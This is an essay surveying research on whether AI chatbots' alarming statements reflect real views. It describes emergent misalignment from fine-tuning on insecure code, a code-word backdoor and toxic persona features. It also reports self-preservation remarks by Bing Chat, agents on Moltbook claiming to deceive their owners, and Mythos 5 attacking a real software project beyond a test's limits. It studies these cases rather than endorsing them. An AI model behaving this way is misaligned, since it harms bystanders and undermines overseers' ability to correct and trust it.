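This fits alarming answers rather well. Many films and novels contain machines that look down on people, so "robots are superior" is a likely line for a robot in text. The original training task doesn't test whether the claim is true. A model that has only processed text also has no direct experience of robots or people.

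The main reply is that we can't infer how a model performs a task from the task itself. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) rely on an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. It learned to produce legal moves nearly all the time. The researchers then trained a second program, a probe, to guess the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

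This result could have been misleading, because the probe itself might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from a list of moves in the activations, even if the model had never represented the board. So the researchers edited the activations to change the contents of a square. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, which is strong evidence that the model was using a representation of the board.

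Another network learned a form of addition in which the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised examples, but later switched to a general method that amounts to adding angles around a circle. The description "it only predicts the next symbol" would have been accurate both before and after the change.

These results refute the claim that a network trained to predict text can only recombine it, but they don't show that any particular sentence it produces is more than recombination. A model could represent an Othello board accurately and still repeat a line about robots from a film. Othello is also a very simple setting, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that its rules resemble a grammar.

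### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. The conversation usually begins with text the user doesn't see, which describes a character such as a helpful assistant, and the model responds as that character plausibly would. But everything the user types adds to this description and can eventually replace it. If the conversation starts to resemble a story about a rogue AI, the model is likely to continue the story.

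On this account, a chatbot that says "robots are superior" is playing a character who would say that. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is a truer voice beneath the character, even when users have tricked a chatbot into making threats. They apply this to Bing Chat, which told a user in 2023 that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. People often write about wanting to survive, so a model that continues their text will often write about it too.

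Shanahan and colleagues support the comparison with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. The researchers point out that a chatbot that first wrote the object in a hidden note would behave differently. Many newer models do write out reasoning before they answer.

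Regenerating an alarming answer several times is a simple way to test it. A model that is making things up will give varied replies to the same question. A model whose training data ended before the 2022 World Cup final might name France as the champions every time, because a well-informed person would have said so at the time. "Robots are superior" is a stray line if it appears in 3 replies out of 100, but a fixed part of the character, at least in that conversation, if it appears in all 100. A deceptive character might also be consistent within that conversation, but it would have to tell different people different things, so asking again in other contexts might expose it.

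Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network itself, but they think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as it does with a character in a novel, because this helps predict what the chatbot will do.

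In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, ending with the words "my secret goal of". This was very leading, because the researchers had supplied the secret goal and left the model only to name it. The model continued with "making paperclips" and went on to discuss how to keep this from the user. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a common example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's training gave it such a goal.

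The main difficulty for the role-play account is that a part someone always plays, and acts on, is hard to distinguish from a personality. Shanahan and colleagues mainly described models before fine-tuning, and they say the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down afterwards.

Marks and colleagues report a result suggesting that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes for other characters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a human user flips a coin. On heads, Claude will have to work out a dice probability, which it tends to choose when it has a choice. On tails, it will have to plan the poisoning of a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across many versions of the test, but the same model before its later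 training gave heads and tails about equal chances.

That leaves several possibilities. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them, like an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character call for higher pay for actors. At the other, the network simulates the Assistant and has no aims at all. Marks and colleagues do not think the coin experiment or their other evidence settles which possibility is correct.

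Even if an answer does express a view, it is hard to say who holds it. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that a chatbot's character is only something the user projects. Several models may take part in producing a single conversation, so Birch thinks there is no continuous mind behind the character. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If he is right, two people using the same chatbot are talking to different entities, and one entity could believe that robots are superior while the other does not.

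### States that work like beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a model has beliefs into two parts, whether it represents the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They think the case for representation is strong. Besides the Othello board, they cite work that found the locations of cities and the dates of events in the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical colour codes for a few shades of red. It could then match shades of blue to their codes, so it must already have represented, to some extent, how colours relate to one another.

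They are much less sure about action. To count as acting, a model would have to produce outputs stable enough that pursuing a goal best explained them. Behaviour in games suggested this in 2024, but they did not find the evidence decisive.

The case is stronger for what *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls language agents, programs that use a language model to form plans and keep written records of what they have observed and intend to do. It argues that, according to a wide range of philosophical theories, such agents can have beliefs and desires. Theories that require a humanlike internal constitution may still exclude them.

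If a model does have such states, researchers should be able to look for the relevant one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", a continuous record of everything relevant that an AI system believes, wants or considers probable. An investigator with a complete log could check whether the system already believed that robots are superior before anyone asked. Chalmers presents thought logging as a challenge for researchers and examines how far existing methods can go towards meeting it.

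A model can represent a claim without accepting it. Marks and colleagues had a model continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job as vice-president. In the continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The model had to represent David's ambition in some way to write this, but that doesn't show that the model itself wanted the job. A researcher who found "robots are superior" in a model's activations would also need to know whether the model accepted the claim or was attributing it to a character.

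The Othello researchers also knew what was on each square, so they could train the probe and check its guesses. There is no agreed list of how much humans and robots are worth that could be used in the same way. The best available test would be to change the suspected state and see whether the model's other answers and choices changed too. This test is close to Dennett's rule but adds an intervention.

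### Vouching and intending

Having a view is different from asserting it. A woman who sincerely says that robots are superior vouches for the claim. Her friends can ask for her reasons, and if those reasons are bad, she should take the claim back. A fortune cookie can contain the sentence "You will travel far" without anyone vouching for it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a chatbot that prints "robots are superior" has made no claim, true or false. An obvious difficulty is that people learn things from chatbots every day, including directions that usually get them to the station.

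Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but that users take part in a make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker and its words have meaning. Users can still learn from this make-believe, and Mallory connects it with how scientists learn from instruments. A user could therefore ask whether "robots are superior" is reliable, as with an instrument reading, without supposing that the chatbot had vouched for it.

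Intentions, in the sense of settled aims, are different again. Marks and colleagues describe agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred result. A system can do all this without asserting anything, as Dennett's chess program does when it tries to win. ALICE, by contrast, states plans it has no means of carrying out.

A chatbot might say "I will take over the world" and then retain nothing from the conversation when it ends, which would make such a plan hard to carry out. But an aim could last in other ways. The program might save notes and read them in later conversations. Its training might also have made it produce the same aim in every conversation, so that thousands of separate copies worked towards one result without communicating.

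Shanahan and colleagues doubt that a chatbot literally has intentions, but they warn against taking much comfort from this. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the aims of a character it is playing can still have real effects. For example, if it plays a swindler and tricks someone into sending money, that person still loses the money.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose that a language model says robots are superior and an investigator wants to know whether this is its own view. The evidence worth collecting depends on the account:

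| Account | Evidence that it is | Evidence that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The system worked out the reply by general methods of learning or reasoning | Somebody wrote the line for that point in the conversation |
| Searle | The machine has causal powers equal to a brain's | It has nothing relevant beyond a running program |
| Dennett | Assuming the view improves predictions of what else the system does | The predictions fail, or its known rules already provide them |
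| Bender and colleagues | Its words have some connection with robots and people themselves | It has only learned which words go together |
| Shanahan and colleagues | None for the model; a steady answer across repeats and contexts shows a stable character | The answer changes when the conversation suggests another part |
| Marks and colleagues | The view helps predict how the Assistant behaves in new situations | A familiar story about AI explains the line better |
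| Goldstein and Levinstein | An internal state represents the claim and affects what the system says and does, in a way that fits stable goals | Editing that state changes nothing else |
| Chalmers | A log of its attitudes includes the claim as something it believes | The log includes the claim only as something a character believes |

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the evidence. Imagine that the model gives the same answer in every conversation and that, when a city lets it allocate scarce electricity, it favours data centres over a hospital. The hospital would be short of power whether or not the view was the model's own, but the accounts would still differ on that question. Under Dennett's rule, the model would probably hold the view. Marks and colleagues could attribute it to the Assistant, Shanahan and colleagues would call it role-play, and Searle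 would say that the machine understood nothing.

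## Experiments that ask and retrain language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, reword it and count the answers to see how steady they are. Nobody can rerun Sophia's interview in Austin to see how often the robot would agree to destroy humans. Researchers can also train a copy of a language model on new text and see which answers change, which helps to show what those answers depend on.

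### How a single answer arises

Google researchers Vinyals and Le (2015) built an early neural chatbot from film subtitles, described in *A Neural Conversational Model*. They trained a network on 62 million sentences of dialogue to predict each sentence from the one before. The subtitles didn't mark who was speaking, so the researchers treated every line as a reply to the previous one, even when the same character was still talking.

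When asked the purpose of life, the program replied "to serve the greater good". It said the purpose of living was "to live forever" and the purpose of existence was "to find out what happens when we get to the planet earth". A newspaper could have presented that last reply as an accidental admission of a plan to invade. When asked what was immoral, the program replied "the fact that you have a child".

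Vinyals and Le describe a "greedy" way of producing replies, in which the program always takes the most likely next word and so gives the same answer to the same words every time. If they used it for these samples, the program's answer about why we are here changed because they replaced "life" with "living" in the question, not by chance. The program answered that it was a leader both when they asked "are you a leader or a follower?" and when they put the follower first, a check that Bentley didn't try on iGod. But it answered that it was a lawyer when they asked about its job and a doctor when they asked what it did.

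Most modern chatbots draw each word at random, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how often they choose unlikely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "No" a 90% probability and "Yes" 10% as the first word of its answer to "Should AI rule people?" The same model will begin its answer with "Yes" one time in ten at a temperature of 1, about one time in 80 at 0.5, and one time in four at 2.

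The first word matters because the model has to continue from it. After "Yes", the most likely continuation is a reason why AI should rule people, so randomly sampling that one word can lead to a whole paragraph of fluent argument.

When companies fine-tune a model to be an assistant, people write examples of good replies, and then people or other models compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. This training makes abusive replies very rare, but not impossible.

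In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about problems older adults face. After a long and ordinary exchange, Gemini told him, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It called him a burden on society and asked him to die. Google told CBS News that language models can sometimes give "non-sensical" responses. It said this one broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

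Every sentence in the message is clear, so "non-sensical" is a poor description. The message was odd because it had nothing to do with the question. Google didn't publish a cause. The homework was partly about the abuse of older people, which may have made hostile text somewhat more likely, but that is a guess.

The message could also have been a very rare output. If a chatbot sent 500 million replies a day, even a one-in-100-million reply would reach about five people a day. Google could have regenerated the reply many times from the same point in the conversation to count how often the abuse recurred, but it published no such count. The message therefore shows that Gemini could produce those words, but very little about how it usually replied to people.

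### Asking the same model many times

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a language model to write 154 sets of test questions. Many of the questions asked whether a model agreed with a statement, such as one about wanting to avoid being shut down. Larger models expressed such wishes more often. They were also more likely to repeat the user's political opinions, which is a reason not to take the wishes at face value. Those models are long out of date, but the method of questioning models on a large scale became popular.

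In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers form a system or are unrelated to one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and told each model to reply with only "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They then repeated the questions with the order swapped, so that a habit of picking A would not look like a preference.

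If a model prefers a parrot to a kayak and a kayak to a bicycle, it should prefer the parrot to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle instead, its preferences are circular. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of sets in the largest models.

They then fitted a number to each event. In their statistical model, event x has an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability that the language model picks x over y is

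Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap between the averages equals the square root underneath, for example, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The fit was better for larger models, so their choices looked more like those of somebody with a single ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues got their alarming results by fitting a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the value a model placed on saving N lives in each country, then calculating how many lives in one country equalled one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. By the same method, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. If asked outright, the same model might well deny valuing one country's people above another's. A more comforting result was that larger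 models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They gave GPT-4o pairs from the same list of 11 countries and asked it to answer on a scale. When the scale had four points, the model favoured some countries over others, as before. When they added a middle point marked "No preference", it chose that point for every pair.

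This result badly weakens the claim that GPT-4o thinks an American is worth a tenth of a Japanese person, but it doesn't show that the earlier answers were noise. An employer who says she has no preference between two applicants, but always picks the same one when she has to choose, has at least a slight leaning. GPT-4o likewise has a leaning that appears when the question rules out a tie. Its training may also have taught it to answer "no preference". Khan and colleagues tested only countries, so their experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also decline to rank its own wellbeing against a person's.

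They also ran tests that did not involve ties. In one, they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of the words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, on job applications, the models' ratings also changed when they had to give their reasons first. A published answer from one model to one survey question about robots and people probably has the same problem.

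Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven of them, using religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the consistency was real and not limited to the 2025 models.

Zhou and Ackerman then checked whether the rankings affected anything else the models did. They asked each model to write an essay, a translation or another short piece for a competition, and told it that if it won, the sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8%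 of the time, so the models had room to improve.

A ranking that predicts nearly every answer to a questionnaire but has no detectable effect on the essays is much less worrying than one that also affects them. However, people don't always write better for a cause they like, and writing quality is only one way a preference could affect behavior. The models did write worse when the prize was plainly harmful.

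Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. They too found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. All 20 tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement. "Are humans better than robots?" calls for one, so an evasive reply may come from this general reluctance and have little to do with robots. Several models also strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. The researchers randomised the order and corrected for this, which isn't possible with a single "A or B" answer posted online.

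### Six thousand examples of bad code

Fine-tuning experiments begin with a model that gives acceptable answers and look for what changes them. Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known one in 2025, and it appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole, without any warning to the user. The examples didn't mention robots, power or the worth of human beings. The researchers then asked the model open questions about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what it thought about humans and AIs.

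Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised dictators or recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is roughly one that acts against what its makers and users want.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Even with the selected questions, someone who asked just one of them once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

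Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out what had caused the change:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough.
- Other models trained on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it to teach a class about security. The hostile answers largely disappeared.
- A third group trained on examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. These models became more willing to help with harm, but they were less likely to volunteer hostile opinions.

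The comparison with the security class is the most interesting because the code was nearly identical. It suggests that the model had learned something about what kind of assistant would slip a security hole into a stranger's program.

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect without code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 pieces of bad advice, each set covering one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, but matching sets of good advice didn't. When a user wanted money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers' strict definition of misalignment required malice or the promotion of something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power was not enough, so ALICE could have said "I can't disclose all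 of my plans yet" without being graded as misaligned.

The effect also appears in models from other companies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Later studies have cast doubt on some of the details. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and code for a security class on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on the insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on the classroom version produced 4.5 to 8.0%, the opposite of the original pattern. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. It now seems safe to say that a narrow set of bad examples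 can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, but it is much less certain how large the change is and how much the apparent intention behind the examples matters.

The retrained model gave hostile answers to many different questions, even though its training examples didn't contain the statement "AIs should enslave humans" and its answers weren't copied from a stranger, as Cleverbot's were. This is good evidence that the retrained model had a fairly broad hostile disposition. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had despised people all along and that the bad code revealed this, since retraining on a slightly different set of 6,000 examples left it polite.

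### The villain in the activations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, in this case 2.1 million, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. From the features that had become most active after the bad training, they picked 1,000 candidates. They added each one to the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted it from the retrained models to see whether their answers improved.

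One of the ten strongest features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded in ordinary text mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misaligned answers. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, satire or fan fiction.

This suggests a simple explanation that fits the role-play account well. The model could already write characters such as villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke, and it could learn to give the bad advice by becoming more like one of them. A villain also has opinions about money, crime and who should rule the world, and the model picked up those too. If so, the model's alarming answers resemble ALICE's, which came from people who knew how robots talk in films.

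Some of the evidence came from the reasoning that models wrote before answering. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded a version of o3-mini for writing insecure code, its reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy persona."

Nadaf tried to find the persona before any bad training. He gave Qwen the same reply twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He did this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences overlapped far more than would be expected by chance.

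He then blocked those directions in the model's activations while training it on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had never seen the bad examples made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit in the examples, so it had little to generalise, which makes the drop to zero less impressive. The result also comes from a single model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

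OpenAI's researchers got rid of nearly all the misaligned answers by retraining the model on only about 120 examples of secure code, and good health advice worked almost as well. But when Rao and colleagues accounted for the length of replies in their own experiments, most of what had looked like a rapid recovery disappeared.

### Stories about AI in the training text

If models learn characters from text, stories about murderous computers might teach them how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small models from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, along with references to hostile fictional machines such as HAL. For the third and fourth, they added millions of invented documents to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the training text. These documents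 showed AIs behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The questions came from articles and textbooks about AI safety, and the invented documents covered only the situations from the articles. The table gives the share of answers that chose the bad action:

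| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the stories didn't cover. The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is weaker. Those stories raised the figure by six points on the questions they were written for but didn't raise it on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% needn't mean that the model had learned to prefer the bad action. Removing text about AI lowered the figure a good deal, which is better evidence that what people write about AI affects how models answer.

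Further training as an assistant narrowed the differences but did not remove them. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. Even the model that had read about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be easier to train a model out of a behaviour it has seen described.

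The experiment was obviously limited, since its models were far weaker than commercial ones, each version was trained only once, and the questions had two ready-made answers. Still, it makes the old film lines harder to dismiss. The line ALICE's writers borrowed from *2001* affected only the inputs that matched its pattern, but a story in a language model's training text could slightly change the model's answers to questions that don't appear in the story.

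### Reassuring answers are trained too

Most people who ask a commercial chatbot whether human beings matter will get a warm yes. Its makers have usually trained it to answer this way, and some of the rules they use are public.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants proposed statements and voted on one another's. The researchers took those with broad support, merged the duplicates and turned them into instructions for comparing two replies. One instruction is to choose the reply "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Two others are to choose the reply less likely to threaten humanity and the reply with "the least jealousy towards humans". Another repeats Asimov's first law nearly word for word. Anthropic then trained a model on these instructions.

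The researchers, rather than the public, wrote some of the examples that started the voting, including a rule against threatening humanity, which they had based on the rules Anthropic already used for Claude.

A reply can win such a comparison just by sounding humble. If a chatbot trained in this way says it doesn't want to rule anyone, that is poor evidence of goodwill, because somebody wanted the program to say it and arranged for it to do so. Sophia's talk of the "purest altruistic intentions" was poor evidence for much the same reason.

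But training a model to give kind replies may change more than those replies. Training on insecure code affected behavior far beyond code, and stories about good AIs improved answers to questions the stories didn't cover. Training on kind replies could likewise make a model behave better in situations its trainers never thought of, though nobody can tell from the replies alone whether it has.

The training is also only partly successful. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published. They used each company's own models to judge the replies of that company's models. By that standard, Anthropic's models followed its rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

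The researchers deliberately included prompts that tended to produce failures, so these figures don't measure everyday behaviour. Google's rules also dated from 2022 and came from an earlier chatbot called Sparrow. The judges sometimes applied rules too literally. One of OpenAI's rules told models to give only generic safety advice in an emergency, so the judges marked replies down for explaining how to perform CPR. A model can therefore break a published rule while doing what nearly everyone would want, and presumably it could also do harm while following one.

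Reassuring answers also call for caution because most people who ask "Do I matter?" want to hear yes, and a chatbot that tries to please will say yes whatever else is true of it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that all 20 of their models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, though they didn't find that the models lied when they had to answer.

### Which answers hold steady

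A modern chatbot will probably still say that people matter when the question is reworded, because its makers trained it on many versions of the question. GPT-4o ranked lives by country consistently only when the question forced it to choose. The models trained on bad code had a real disposition to hostility, but it showed up in a minority of answers, so anyone who wants to detect it has to ask many questions and report how often the answers are hostile. Gemini's message to the student can't be grouped with any of these results until somebody can reproduce it.

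Hostile answers are also more likely on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's activations before the bad training partly predicted which answers would go wrong. A test that happened to use the safer questions would make the retrained model look fine.

Friendly answers can also be consistent and still misleading. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on their test at that point.

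Betley and colleagues deliberately made a more extreme version. They trained a model to write insecure code when a request contained a particular code word, and secure code otherwise. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the code word was present, but almost never without it. Someone who didn't know the word could have asked the model about the importance of human beings many times, in many ways, and found almost nothing wrong.

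## Whether the words match the conduct

People usually judge whether a threat is serious by what the speaker does next. The early chatbots could only return text, so Jabberwacky had no way of leaving when it told a threatening user that it had to leave.

Modern AI agents have conduct to compare with their words, because they can post on websites or run code, often without a person approving each step. To find out whether alarming words predict harmful acts, a researcher would need to follow the agents that talk calmly as well as those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 agents write about wiping out humanity and one of them later does some damage. If 49 of the other 980 also do some damage, the rate is 5% in both groups, so the talk didn't predict the damage. A researcher who followed only the 20 could mistake the one case for a warning that came true.

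### What agents post about humans

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a forum like Reddit that only AI agents are supposed to join. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents that had founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete.

In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) analysed an archive of about 1.1 million posts and as many comments from 103,408 agents. They searched for general claims about humans, using phrases such as "humans are" and "humans tend to". They left out sentences that mentioned only "people", because agents on Moltbook often use that word for one another. After removing advertising and cryptocurrency posts, they had 17,343 sentences from about 1.4% of all the posts.

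The language model GPT-5.1 then labelled each sentence, using its post as context, for whether it really generalised about humans, what it was about and whether it was favourable. Three students independently labelled 280 of the items. The model's label for whether a sentence was a generalisation matched the students' majority label 90% of the time.

GPT-5.1 found 10,943 generalisations. Just over half were descriptions, such as "Humans crave attention", and most of these were neutral. The other 5,248 were judgements of humans' competence, independence, friendliness or morality. About 73% of these were negative, and more than two-thirds of them concerned competence. One example is "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory", meaning that people forget where they learned things. This is not a threat, and many psychologists would probably agree with it.

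Nobody knows how common talk of extinction or enslavement was. Xu and colleagues looked for it separately, by searching for words of hostility to humans and reading the posts they found. This is a sensible way to find the worst posts, but it can't produce a rate. They mention only "a small set of posts", which they sorted into four groups. Some posts discussed manipulating the agents' owners, some dismissed human supervision as useless, some called humans obsolete, and the most extreme called for people's enslavement or removal. The closest figure to a count is 81 of the 10,943 generalisations, or 0.7%, which used a label that reduces people to their biology, such as "wetware brains". But that figure counts insults, and an agent can call for human extinction without using one.

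One post did describe conduct. An agent claimed to run its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner entered the room, so that the owner would think it was working hard when it was really writing witty replies for Moltbook. Other agents replied with similar tricks. If true, this was a small deception of a real person, but it may well be a joke, and the post is the only evidence that the fan ever sped up. Xu and colleagues studied only what agents wrote, so their work can't show whether the agents that insulted humans treated their owners any worse than the others did.

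It is also unclear whether the agents were ruder about humans than people are. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, names the lack of a comparison with a human forum as its most important gap. That comparison matters here too, because people on Reddit also complain about human stupidity.

### Who was behind the posts

People had a good deal of influence over many of Moltbook's posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that shape an agent's beliefs, manner and choice of topics. An owner could have an agent play a robot revolutionary, so a hostile post doesn't necessarily reflect any intent of the agent's own.

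A security failure also let people post directly as any agent, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents people were prompting. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours scores slightly more than 1. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and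 those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower figure for roughly the same period. It estimates that people were steering 15 to 20% of active posters to some degree and that most of the others were fully autonomous. The estimate is based on posting patterns and disclosures in the agents' profiles.

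Li's figure may be too high, because an agent can post irregularly for other reasons, such as an unreliable computer. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that the irregular agents had attentive owners, but those owners may not have written or prompted the posts.

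Neither estimate is specifically about hostile posts. Li comes closer by tracing six viral themes on the site to the agents that first posted about them. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one grew out of the site's design, and one had an unclear origin. According to Li, the anti-human manifestos came overwhelmingly from agents that people seemed to be prompting. The most famous posts therefore shouldn't be treated as a sample of what agents say when left alone.

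An agent can also get a hostile position from something it has read. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a simulated programming team a text promoting a cause, which was whale welfare in some trials and "AI supremacy" (the dominance of AI systems over human ones) in others. Some of the other agents, which had started with only a programming job, ended up advocating AI supremacy in their own notes. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. An agent that declares AIs should rule may therefore have picked up the position from a text it read recently, and a different text might have led it to advocate whale welfare instead.

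### An attack the model called harmful

An agent can also give mild answers and behave badly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

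During the attack, the model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Each replay began just before the attack, with a summary of the model's work so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From the same starting point, they then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

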